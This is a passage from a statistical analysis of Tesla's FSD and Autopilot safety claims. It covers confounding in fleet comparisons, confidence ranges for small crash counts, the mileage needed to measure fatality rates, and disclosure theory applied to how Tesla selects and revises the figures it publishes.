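Tesla acknowledges the same gap in its dossier. Its comparisons across the fleet do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, such as how many unprotected turns, heavy merges or construction zones a drive included. Tesla argues that road class is a reasonable stand-in, because roads of the same class tend to have similar speeds, traffic and numbers of junctions, but concedes that some confounding may remain within each class. It therefore tells regulators not to read the results as causal estimates.

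In March 2026, Tesla used stronger wording on its consumer page, describing the size of the safety improvement as "clear and undeniable", based mainly on the same comparison with manually driven Teslas. The underlying data don't justify this wording.

Could the missing conditions account for the whole of the remaining 48% reduction? One of them alone probably couldn't. Suppose that a fifth of manual miles were in some kind of bad conditions, and that owners never used FSD in them. A system with no effect on safety would then reach a ratio of 0.52 only if those miles were nearly six times as dangerous as the rest. That is a wider gap than the one between local streets and highways, and owners surely don't avoid FSD altogether at night or in the rain. Small differences multiply, though. If traffic, weather, lighting and difficulty each made FSD's miles 15% less risky than manual ones, then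 together they would give

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52

which is the whole of the remaining advantage. The 15% is invented, and the true figures could be smaller or even point the other way. Differences between owners, and the newer cars in the FSD group, would come on top.

One of Tesla's studies, which compares lane changes, does match the owners. Its manual group includes only cars with Hardware 4 whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, Tesla counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.01, far below the 0.48 for minor collisions per highway mile.

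An effect that large is hard to attribute to the software. Drivers often take the wheel to cut across for a late exit or squeeze into a queue, so the awkward lane changes end up in the manual group. Much also depends on how Tesla classifies a lane change that starts with FSD on and ends with the driver steering. Matching the owners doesn't fix either problem.

### Taking the choice away from drivers

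A randomised trial would deal with all of this. Tesla can enable FSD remotely, so it could give the software to a randomly chosen group of cars for a year and withhold it from the rest. It would have to compare all the collisions in each group, whether or not FSD was on at the time. If it counted only the miles with FSD on, the result would again depend on when and where drivers chose to use it.

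The comparison would need a lot of cars because the effect would be diluted. If owners with access used FSD for a third of their miles, and it cut major collisions on those miles by 48%, the group's total would fall by about 16% at most. At the collision rates in the dossier, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 110,000 cars in each group for a year, and Tesla has more than three million cars on American roads.

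Nobody appears to have run such a trial. Lennox and colleagues found that studies of real crashes with Level 2 systems used two designs, neither of them randomised. In one, researchers compare cars that have the system with similar cars that don't, whether or not it was switched on. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims, did this for Tesla, Nissan, BMW and Audi systems and found a statistically significant drop in at least one type of claim for all but Nissan's. This design removes the effect of drivers choosing when to engage the system, but buyers still choose whether to pay for it, and carmakers may sell it in a package with other safety equipment.

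The other design compares driving with the system on and off, as Tesla does. In a 2022 study of Super Cruise, researchers limited the comparison to roads where the system could operate and worked out from General Motors' data how often drivers used it there. This was a sensible way to control for location, but the study had only eight relevant crashes and its result was inconclusive.

Lennox and colleagues conclude that every statistically significant crash result published by the time they wrote pointed to lower risk. Koopman notes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety regards features like FSD as conveniences, not safety features. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the favourable results come from studies that do not control for some of the drivers' choices.

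Tesla could get closer to an answer without a trial. It could match each stretch of FSD driving with manual driving by the same owner on the same road at a similar time. It already counts collisions by day, so adding the hour looks feasible. It could also check whether the total collision rate of its cars fell in each European country after FSD launched there, compared with countries that were still waiting. FSD arrived in the Netherlands in April 2026, in Lithuania and Estonia in May, and in Denmark and Belgium in June. With about 70,000 users across the five countries by September, an effect on the total rates might take a while to show.

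Outsiders can't do any of these analyses with the data that companies must now report. In their June 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey, the two senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions along with crashes. With that data, outsiders could at least repeat the road-mix calculation for every maker.

### From supervised to driverless

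Even a perfect trial of FSD (Supervised) would measure the software and its supervising driver together. Without the driver, the crash rate could be slightly higher or hundreds of times higher, depending on how many of the software's mistakes drivers now catch.

Counting takeovers would help only partly. Drivers take over for many harmless reasons, such as choosing a parking space. When they take over because of danger, the company has to estimate what the software would have done next, for example by simulating the following seconds. Tesla says in the dossier that drivers are disengaging FSD less often and calls this a sign of growing safety. It refers readers to its study of distraction and fatigue for the figures, but that study gives only rates of driver fatigue.

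Drivers may also watch the software less closely as it improves. Lennox and colleagues reviewed studies with mixed results on this. In one, drivers using Level 2 systems directed 64% of their glances at the road ahead, against 76% when driving manually. Another found no such difference. Tesla reports that its driver monitoring issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of FSD lane changes, which it takes as evidence that drivers are attentive. That is still about 13 million of the 513 million lane changes.

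Tesla's European test drives give some indication of how the software performs with less human help. The company trained its test drivers to intervene as little as possible, and says that figures from these drives therefore show FSD's "true performance" on European roads. One measure is how often automatic emergency braking activates, which happens when the car detects an imminent collision. On local access roads in North America, customers using FSD had 84% fewer of these events per mile than manual drivers. On the same class of road in Europe, the test fleet had 4% more than manual drivers.

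Tesla points out that the European figure covers only 37 events in 54,000 miles and mixes several software versions, but its margin of error, from about 26% fewer events to 44% more, is still far from the North American result. European streets are different, and test drivers may seek out difficult ones. But part of the gap could come from American owners taking over, or never switching FSD on, in places where it performs poorly. On the other classes of road, the test fleet still had at least 70% fewer events.

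Only driverless miles give direct evidence about driverless operation. In January 2026, Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis, which run a modified version of FSD. Motorhead counts 24 crashes, including minor ones, in nearly two million driverless miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. Fortune's earlier estimate for the same service, with monitors on board, was one every 57,000 miles. By these figures, the cars crashed no more often without a monitor, but both mileages are approximate and the service may have changed its routes in between.

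The robotaxi record still includes five crashes in which a remote employee was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed on its own before the employee took over.

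## How much can a small number of crashes show?

Tesla's robotaxis have driven few miles without a human on board, and luck strongly affects the number of crashes over short distances. A careful driver can have two crashes in a month, and a careless one can go years without any. A comparison between a handful of crashes and a baseline therefore needs an estimate of how far chance could have moved the crash rate from its long-run value.

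### Putting a range around a count

Statisticians usually work this out with the Poisson distribution, a formula for rare events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If a car's true crash rate implies an average of m crashes over some distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. A fleet that averages four crashes per million miles will have exactly four in only about 20% of its million-mile stretches, and none at all in about 2%.

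People usually know the count and want the average, so they use the formula in reverse. Suppose a fleet has had 12 crashes. If its true average were 21.0, it would have 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if its true average were 6.2, it would have 12 or more only 2.5% of the time. Averages outside those limits would make a count that low or that high even less likely, so the 95% confidence range runs from about 6 to 21. Ranges calculated this way contain the true average at least 95% of the time.

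The range narrows relative to the count as crashes accumulate. With 12 crashes, the true average could be from about half the count to about 75% above it. With 120, it could be from about 17% below the count to about 20% above it.

The calculation is simpler for a fleet with no crashes. If the true average is m, the probability of zero crashes is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is about 3. A true average above 3 would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. This gives the rule of three: after zero crashes in N miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N. The remaining 5% covers only the chance of a clean record when the true rate is above the limit. The range for 12 crashes leaves 2.5% at each end, and using 2.5% here would raise the limit to about 3.7/N.

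### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". The cars drove those miles in six cities in two states, according to the Fox Business article *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*.

With no notable incidents in 380,000 miles, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at 3 ÷ 380,000, or one per 127,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the US average in November 2025 was one major collision per 699,000 miles. If a notable incident means a major collision, an average American driver would have about 0.5 of them in 380,000 miles, and would have none 58% of the time. Even a service with five times the average driver's rate would have none about 7% of the time. A very safe service would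 also be expected to have none, so the result does little to separate good robotaxis from bad ones.

By the same rule, Tesla would need to drive about 2.1 million miles without a major collision to show a rate no worse than that US average. It would need about 6.6 million to show a rate no worse than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which have one major collision per 2.2 million miles.

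Tesla did not define "notable". Elluswamy said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", so there had been some incidents he did not consider notable. Tesla's count of major collisions includes crashes regardless of blame. If "notable" excludes crashes that other drivers caused, a fair baseline should exclude them too. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, compared the claim with at least 17 robotaxi incidents in government documents by May, but did not say how many involved unsupervised cars.

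A statement by the RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, has the same problem. *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the RDW has found no "relevant" incident with FSD (Supervised) since it approved the software in April. The RDW had said the same in June, after about 24 million km. But Tesla counted three collisions in 23.6 million km in the Netherlands up to 5 June, so "relevant" evidently leaves out some collisions. Readers can't put a useful limit on the rate of relevant incidents without knowing which incidents count as relevant.

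Tesla's mileage has grown quickly since July. Dow reported that the unsupervised total had reached one million miles by 3 September. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari wrote in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that included miles with a human supervisor. At the US average rate, about 14 major collisions would be expected over 10 million miles. A collision count over that distance would be useful, but Tesla did not give one with the mileage.

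### Twelve collisions in Europe

Tesla's European figures for FSD (Supervised) also rest on few collisions, but the distance is much greater. Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, gives the figures to 26 July. On highways in the five countries that allow the software, cars using it had no collisions in 41.9 million km. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 429.3 million km. At the manual rate, the FSD group would have had

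41.9 × (88 ÷ 429.3) ≈ 8.6 collisions

If the average is 8.6 collisions, the probability of seeing none is about 1 in 5,400. The manual rate is uncertain because it comes from only 88 collisions, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 1 in 3,600. The two groups therefore almost certainly differed in their collision rates, but the calculation can't show whether the software or the owners' choice of easier miles caused the difference.

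Tesla advertised the highway result as 8.5 times safer than manual driving, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ. The FSD group had no highway collisions, so calculating a multiple would mean dividing by zero. Tesla may have divided by one instead, because the manual rate predicts 8.6 collisions, which is close to the advertised figure. By the rule of three, the data supported a claim of at least 2.9 times fewer collisions (8.6 ÷ 3). Four weeks later the FSD group had three highway collisions in 65.5 million km, and Tesla's highway multiple had dropped to 5.1.

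The overall multiple also changed, from 3.5 in June, when the data covered only the Netherlands, to 5.2 in July and 4.1 in August. The next table gives a 95% range for each count of collisions and the resulting range for the advantage.

| Data from 10 April to | FSD distance | FSD collisions | Range for the count | Tesla's multiple | Range for the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June (Netherlands only) | 23.6 million km | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 to 17 |
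| 26 July | 65.7 million km | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 to 14 |
| 24 August | 102.1 million km | 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 to 8 |

All three multiples are compatible with a constant advantage of, say, fourfold. The rise from 3.5 to 5.2 and the later drop to 4.1 are therefore only weak evidence that the software got better and then worse. Half of the 12 collisions happened in the last 36 million km, about a third of the distance. If the collision rate had stayed the same, at least half would still have fallen in that stretch by chance about 23% of the time.

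The ranges ignore the uncertainty in the manual rate, which is small because the manual group had 627 collisions by August. The smaller of the two collision counts determines nearly all of a range's width. Waymo illustrates this with a simulation based on its own 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human drivers in the comparison had driven more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly changed the range around Waymo's estimated crash reduction. Doubling Tesla's manual data would likewise hardly narrow the range for FSD.

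Even at the lower end of the range, FSD's rate in August was less than half the manual rate. Adjusting for the mix of roads lowers the August multiple to about 3.1, with a range of roughly 1.7 to 5.5. So chance and road type together don't explain the whole difference, though weather, traffic and the choice of drivers still could. A confidence range accounts only for chance, so it would be no wider if Tesla's cars had failed to report half of their collisions.

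The source of the counts matters for the same reason. Alvarez writes that Reuters independently verified them, but in the Reuters report, Mannes attributes them to Tesla and mentions no check.

A company can get more data from the same distance by counting events that are more common than crashes. Tesla reports that its European FSD cars had 13.8 times fewer automatic emergency braking activations, 8.0 times fewer harsh braking events and 7.6 times fewer hard swerves than its manually driven cars. These rates have much narrower uncertainty ranges than a rate based on 12 collisions, but they don't measure crashes. All three differences are much larger than the 4.1-fold difference in collisions, so the difference in hard braking can't be used to work out the difference in crashes. A system may also brake hard less often because it fails to notice some hazards.

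### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are far rarer than the collisions in Tesla's European data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and began with the most favourable case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash.

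They treated each mile as a separate trial. If the probability of a death in any mile is F, the probability of n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to make that probability 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three implies that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distances are manageable for more common outcomes, at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

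The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. After one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and after two, about 578 million. The distance also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. That would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept 50% confidence as proof that a robotaxi is as safe as a human driver.

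Showing that a fleet is *better* than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. Suppose its true fatality rate is 20% lower, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock wanted 95% confidence in the result and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. These two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 on the normal distribution, the bell curve that approximates the Poisson when counts are large. In units of 100 million miles, the distance is

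0.872 × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (1.09 − 0.872))² ≈ 113

or about 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement it is 215 billion, about 7% of the distance that all Americans drive in a year.

Large improvements are easier to prove. A fleet that cut deaths by 80% would have an 87% chance of no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, which is few enough to pass the test.

Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet whose mileage is public, had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. With so few deaths expected, only a record of no deaths would stand out as better. Waymo says it does not have enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. It has far more miles than it needs to detect its reduction in injuries, which is about 80%.

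Tesla has data from many more miles, but a human was supervising the system. Owners had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with FSD by February 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada. At the 2013 rate, about 90 deaths would be expected over that distance, which is enough for a meaningful comparison, but Tesla doesn't publish a fatality rate. Its robotaxis would need to drive at least 27 times their announced 10 million miles to reach RAND's minimum.

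The human baseline also changes. The US fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle designs, according to Kalra and Paddock. If it takes ten years to show that a fleet is safe, the baseline may be out of date by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety", and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and limited pilot programmes. Waymo has tried something similar, running its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. This produces evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen, but it depends on how accurately the simulation represents what the other drivers would have done.

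### When the software changes

All these calculations assume a steady crash rate, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo's 271.3 million miles span several software releases and different cars. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing its sixth-generation system for driverless operation in a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. An old release's clean record is evidence about a new one only if the new one is at least as safe.

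Counting each release separately would avoid that assumption, but it leaves less data for each estimate. If a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death, split equally among ten releases, each release would have 27.5 million miles. The upper limit for any one of them would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Waymo pools its miles because, it says, splitting them reduces statistical power. It notes that researchers commonly do the same for other safety systems, even combining several manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking. Because Waymo's mileage has grown so fast, recent releases count more in its total than early ones.

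A crash rate pooled across software versions can hide a bad update, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has had 40 serious crashes in 200 million miles, and that an update then doubles its crash rate. Over the next 20 million miles it has eight crashes instead of four, but the pooled rate rises only from 0.20 to 0.22 per million miles. It would be hard to tell that the update was worse even from the new release's record alone, because a fleet that averages four crashes over that distance has eight or more about 5% of the time. Pooling can also hide a good update, because an old, poor record can make the current software look worse than it is.

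Software can also break the assumption that crashes are independent. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a faulty update can reach a whole fleet overnight, and several cars may then crash for the same reason. Crash counts will then vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, so the true range will be wider than the calculated one. A fleet with millions of crash-free miles on one software release could still have a cluster of crashes after the next.

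Waymo decides whether a new release is ready by testing it against acceptance criteria, not by relying on road mileage. After deployment, it uses the crash record to check that this process works. The crash rate on its website is therefore an average over past software versions, and confidence in the current version depends largely on tests that the rate doesn't include.

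## What does a company's choice of what to publish reveal?

Companies choose which safety figures to publish from a much larger set of data. Tesla can count collisions by day, road type and generation of onboard computer, and it publishes a few of the possible combinations. Around 1980, economists began working out what buyers should conclude when a seller discloses some facts and withholds others. Their reasoning helps to distinguish suspicious omissions from ordinary ones.

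### Why silence ought to be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can print the number on it for free. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A seller who prints "at least six" must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by printing "at least seven". A seller who prints nothing must have none. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the label allows, and the seller does best by printing the true number.

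Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which each round of disclosure lowers what people expect of those who stay silent, which leads more of them to disclose. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use the example of students whose grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 show their grades to employers. Employers would expect the others to average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by showing theirs. Employers would then expect the remaining students to average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This continues until only students with the lowest possible grade have nothing to gain by showing it.

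Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that a seller will disclose everything that matters to buyers if the buyers know it has the facts and can detect any withholding. By that logic, a company that published its rate of airbag crashes but not its rate of injuries would be admitting that its injury rate was terrible.

### Why companies can stay silent anyway

Milgrom's proof works only if buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of safety figures can't verify this, and often don't know which data a company has. Milgrom suggested modelling this uncertainty but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's earnings. In the version that Smith teaches, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none.

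Suppose that some of the students have no grades to show. A silent student may then be hiding a bad grade or have none. Students with grades stay silent as long as their grade is below the average that employers expect of silent students. If p is the share of students without grades, and the other grades are spread evenly, the share of the others who stay silent works out at

√p ÷ (1 + √p)

If a quarter of the students have no grades, a third of the rest (those below about 2.67) hide theirs. If only 4% have none, a sixth of the rest still hide theirs. Silence remains a mildly bad sign, because silent students are below average as a group, but it no longer proves that a student has the lowest grades.

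Disclosure also has drawbacks. If showing a grade carried a penalty equal to 0.2 grade points, every student below 2.4 would keep quiet. For a carmaker, disclosure might provide material for lawsuits or help competitors by revealing the software's weak points. Smith notes that companies often redact contracts in their filings even though everyone knows they have the full text, so these drawbacks explain the redactions better than any doubt about whether the companies have the information.

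Grossman suggests that when a fact about a product can't be checked, the seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can see, such as a breakdown. Similarly, a carmaker could accept liability for every crash that happened with its system on. With Level 2 driver-assistance systems, the driver remains responsible.

Unravelling also depends on suspicious readers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a laboratory game to test whether people are suspicious enough. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or left the report blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If everyone had reasoned like Grossman's buyers, senders would have reported every number from 2 to 5, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever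 they saw a blank.

Senders instead reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the blanks. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would guess were accurate on average, and closely matched how much they withheld. A sender with a 2 gains by staying silent if receivers guess above 2 when they see a blank. If senders hid only 1s and 2s, the best guess for a blank would be 1.5, but a receiver who treated a blank as no information would guess 3.

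Players trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Car buyers don't get that feedback either, because nobody tells them later what the missing figure was.

### The best of ten measures

A company can also mislead with true figures by choosing which ones to publish. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of a seller's facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that every hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer needs to know how many facts the seller had to choose from.

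Suppose a driving system is exactly as safe as the baseline, and the company has ten equally valid measures of its safety, such as airbag crashes, injury claims and police reports. On each measure the baseline predicts 100 events. By chance, the count on any one measure will usually be within about 10 of that. If the company picks one measure in advance, it has a 17.1% chance of finding at least 10% fewer events than the baseline. If it calculates all ten and publishes the lowest, the chance is

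1 − (1 − 0.171)^10 ≈ 0.85

and the published reduction will average about 15%. Every number is correct, and the system has no effect on safety.

Someone who knew about all ten measures could correct for the company's choice of which to publish. If a single measure is picked in advance, a reduction of 17% or more would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. The largest reduction among ten measures would have to be about 26% to be as unlikely.

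The example assumes that the measures vary independently, but real measures share many of the same crashes and so tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the average published reduction drops to about 11%. More data also shrinks it. With 10,000 expected events on each measure, the best of ten would show a reduction of only about 1.5%. Luck in choosing among measures can't explain a claimed sevenfold reduction based on hundreds of collisions.

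Driving more miles does not reduce the differences caused by definitions and baselines. Even after a trillion miles, Tesla's eightfold advantage over the US average would still be much larger than its 2.4-fold advantage over its own manually driven cars.

### Tesla's changing comparison group

Tesla's first quarterly report, in October 2018, gave one accident per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.92 million with it off, compared with one per 492,000 nationally, according to *Tesla's autopilot is better than you, statistically* (2018). Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot drives better than humans, company stats reveal* explained that Tesla's counts included near misses, whereas the national figure covered only crashes. Including near misses made Tesla look worse, so not all of its early decisions favoured the company.

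By 2019 Tesla was splitting manual driving into two groups, one with active safety features and one without. For the second quarter, InsideEVs' *Tesla Q2 Vehicle Safety Report Provides Updated Autopilot & Fire Data* quotes one accident per 2.19 million miles with those features and one per 1.41 million without. Autopilot's figure was one per 3.27 million miles, about 1.5 times the distance for manual driving with the features and 2.3 times the distance without them.

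Starting with its report for the second quarter of 2021, Tesla stopped publishing the more demanding comparison. Electrek wrote that the remaining category covered driving without Autopilot or any active safety features, but Tesla's own label, "no Autosteer and active safety features", was ambiguous. Later reports called the category driving without Autopilot technology, which most readers would take to mean all manual driving.

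| Quarter | Miles per crash with Autopilot | Miles per crash in the comparison group | Comparison group | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 (with near misses) | 3.34 million | 1.92 million | Without Autopilot | 1.7 |
| Q2 2019 | 3.27 million | 2.19 million | Without Autopilot, with active safety features | 1.5 |
| Q2 2019 | 3.27 million | 1.41 million | Without either | 2.3 |
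| Q4 2021 | 4.31 million | 1.59 million | Without Autopilot | 2.7 |
| Q3 2022 | 6.26 million | 1.71 million | Without Autopilot technology | 3.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 6.36 million | 993,000 | Without Autopilot technology | 6.4 |

Autopilot's advantage over Teslas driven without it seems to have grown almost fourfold since 2018, but Autopilot's own miles between crashes less than doubled. The rest of the increase came from the comparison group, which now goes far fewer miles between crashes.

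In January 2023, Tesla replaced its figures for every quarter back to 2018. Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* compares the new page with old copies saved by the Internet Archive. Autopilot's crash rates fell by only 3.6% on average, while the rates for driving without Autopilot changed much more and ended up close to the old rates for driving without active safety features. That is odd if the new figures for driving without Autopilot include all manual driving, because automatic emergency braking switches itself back on whenever the driver starts the car. Insurance researchers also found that about 93% of drivers leave their front crash prevention on.

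Tesla's later publications support Goodall's suspicion. The last row of the table gives 993,000 miles per crash without Autopilot technology. On Tesla's FSD page, manually driven cars went about 2.3 million miles per crash with active safety features and 855,000 without them, so the 993,000 is far closer to the figure for cars without the features. The two publications cover different periods, but both count crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint fired. Compared with the 2.3 million figure, cars using Autopilot would have gone about 2.8 times as far per crash, instead of 6.4 times.

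Tesla's comparison figure also varies widely between quarters. It rose from 955,000 miles per crash in the first quarter of 2024 to 1.45 million in the second, then fell from 1.51 million to 963,000 between the same two quarters of 2025. If the figure covered all manual driving, it would be based on thousands of crashes a quarter, and chance would move it by only a percent or two. Swings this large suggest that it covers a much smaller group, or that Tesla changed which crashes it counted.

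Tesla may have meant to compare driving with all its technology to driving with none of it, and then shortened the label without noticing that this changed the meaning. Either way, readers see what looks like a comparison between driving with the software on and driving with it off, but the difference probably also includes the benefit of automatic emergency braking.

### Two gaps in the series

Tesla had promised to publish its safety figures every quarter. It released the figures for the last two quarters of 2021 together, then nothing for about a year. When the reports resumed in January 2023, Tesla said it had found events in which no restraint had deployed, events it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records, according to Not Tesla App's *With an attentive driver, Tesla's Autopilot is 10x safer*.

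That explanation is believable, partly because the missing quarters turned out to be good. Autopilot went 6.26 million miles between crashes in the third quarter of 2022, a result a company would normally want to publish. The revision did not create the improvement either, since it barely changed the figure for the last quarter of 2021. *Tesla Autopilot report shows improving safety record* gives the original figure as 4.31 million miles, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Q4 2022 Vehicle Safety Report* gives the revised one as 4.35 million.

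After the report for the last quarter of 2022, Tesla stopped publishing again. It eventually released all four quarters of 2023 at once, which InsideEVs covered in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Shows Little To No Improvement For 2023*. The first quarter of 2024 was much better, at 7.63 million miles per crash. Electrek accused Tesla of stopping publication when the data looked bad and resuming when they improved. The timing fits, but Tesla also published the disappointing quarters, so it delayed the bad news without suppressing it.

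What a reader should infer from a gap depends on how often the company goes quiet for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all quarters are bad and that a company withholds 60% of its bad quarters and 20% of its good ones. A missing quarter then has a

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%

chance of being bad. If the company is so disorganised that it also withholds half of its good quarters, the chance is only about 55%. One of Tesla's two gaps contained good quarters and the other contained flat ones. On that small sample, its silences were weak evidence about the missing figures.

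### Falling figures and a new method

Tesla kept publishing in 2025 while its Autopilot figures got worse. Electrek's *Tesla's own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025) compared the same quarters of successive years, which avoids most of the effect of winter darkness and weather. Miles between crashes fell by 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.8% in the second. In the third they fell by 10%, from 7.08 million (Kothari, *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, 2024) to 6.36 million (Electrek, *Tesla's Autopilot safety data is getting worse*). Tesla reduced its advertised safety multiple from ten to nine.

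The unravelling argument can't easily explain why a company volunteers bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or may fear lawsuits if they stay quiet. A company that publishes figures regularly also knows that people will notice if it stops.

The evidence doesn't justify Electrek's certainty that Autopilot had become less safe. Even if nothing had changed, all three comparisons would come out worse one time in eight. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the 10% drop only if each quarter contained about 670 crashes, which would take some 4.5 billion miles of Autopilot driving. Tesla did not publish the crash counts or the mileage in these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether there were that many. The mix of roads may also have changed.

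The FSD (Supervised) page that Tesla opened in November 2025 was an improvement in several ways. It separated highways from other roads, included Tesla's first published definitions of major and minor collisions, and brought back a comparison group that Tesla had dropped in 2021, manually driven cars with active safety features. The innocent explanation for these changes is that Tesla was responding to requests for better data, including a public one from a co-chief executive of Waymo.

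The change also let Tesla replace a falling series with one that covered a different product and had no history. Autopilot's multiple had just dropped to nine after three poor comparisons.

Comparing Tesla's older and newer FSD figures does not establish a trend. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* reported in 2023 that Tesla's impact report gave 0.31 accidents per million miles for FSD off the highway, or one per 3.2 million. Tesla's November 2025 page gave one major collision per 2.9 million miles. The software may have got slightly worse, more people may have started using it in difficult places, or Tesla may have changed which crashes it counts.

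### The missing death rate

Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) refers to "incontrovertible data" that the technology is saving lives, but Tesla does not publish a death rate for Autopilot or FSD. Tesla explains that its cars don't record deaths, in effect claiming that it has no death rate to disclose.

Leaving out a count of deaths could be the responsible choice. A car can't record whether a passenger died in hospital a week later, and a count based on incomplete reports would be too low, which would make the software look safer than it is.

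Tesla does have some information about fatal crashes. When NHTSA investigated Autopilot, it tabulated fatal crashes from January 2018 to August 2023, relying partly on accounts, videos and data logs from Tesla. Outsiders have begun to identify other fatal crashes. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) converts the timestamps in Tesla's heavily redacted crash reports to NHTSA into local time, then matches the reports by city, vehicle and outcome with fatal crashes in the local press. Tesla could do this far more easily because it knows which cars were involved.

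A company has less room to choose a flattering definition for deaths than for any other outcome. The federal register of fatal crashes provides a national baseline, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether a tow-away crash is equivalent to an airbag crash. Tesla's missing death rate is therefore more suspicious than either gap in its quarterly reports, although readers can't infer from its absence whether the rate is high. Tesla could publish the number of deaths it knows about and describe it as a minimum.

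### How far a partial release can take a reader

A published crash count is useful as a minimum, because a company has little reason to invent collisions. Tesla's February 2026 data contain 830 major collisions with FSD, so readers can assume there were at least about that many. Missed transmissions or crashes just outside the five-second window could only add to the total. The minimum isn't completely firm, since Tesla's 2023 revision removed events it had counted twice. The count also doesn't establish a minimum crash rate, because the rate depends on a mileage figure that Tesla calculates and has revised.

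A company that can choose among several honest comparisons will tend to advertise one of the more favorable ones, so an independent analyst should expect to find a smaller advantage. The corrections for crash definitions and road types each reduced Tesla's advantage. But if the company's own data contain errors that count against it, as the near misses did in 2018, even its most favorable comparison could understate how safe the system is.

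A trend within one series can be informative even if the level is wrong, because a constant bias cancels out in year-to-year comparisons. The company has to keep its definitions fixed, and readers need the crash counts to judge whether a change is larger than chance would produce. It also helps to save copies, because a company may replace old figures on its site, as Tesla did with its revision.

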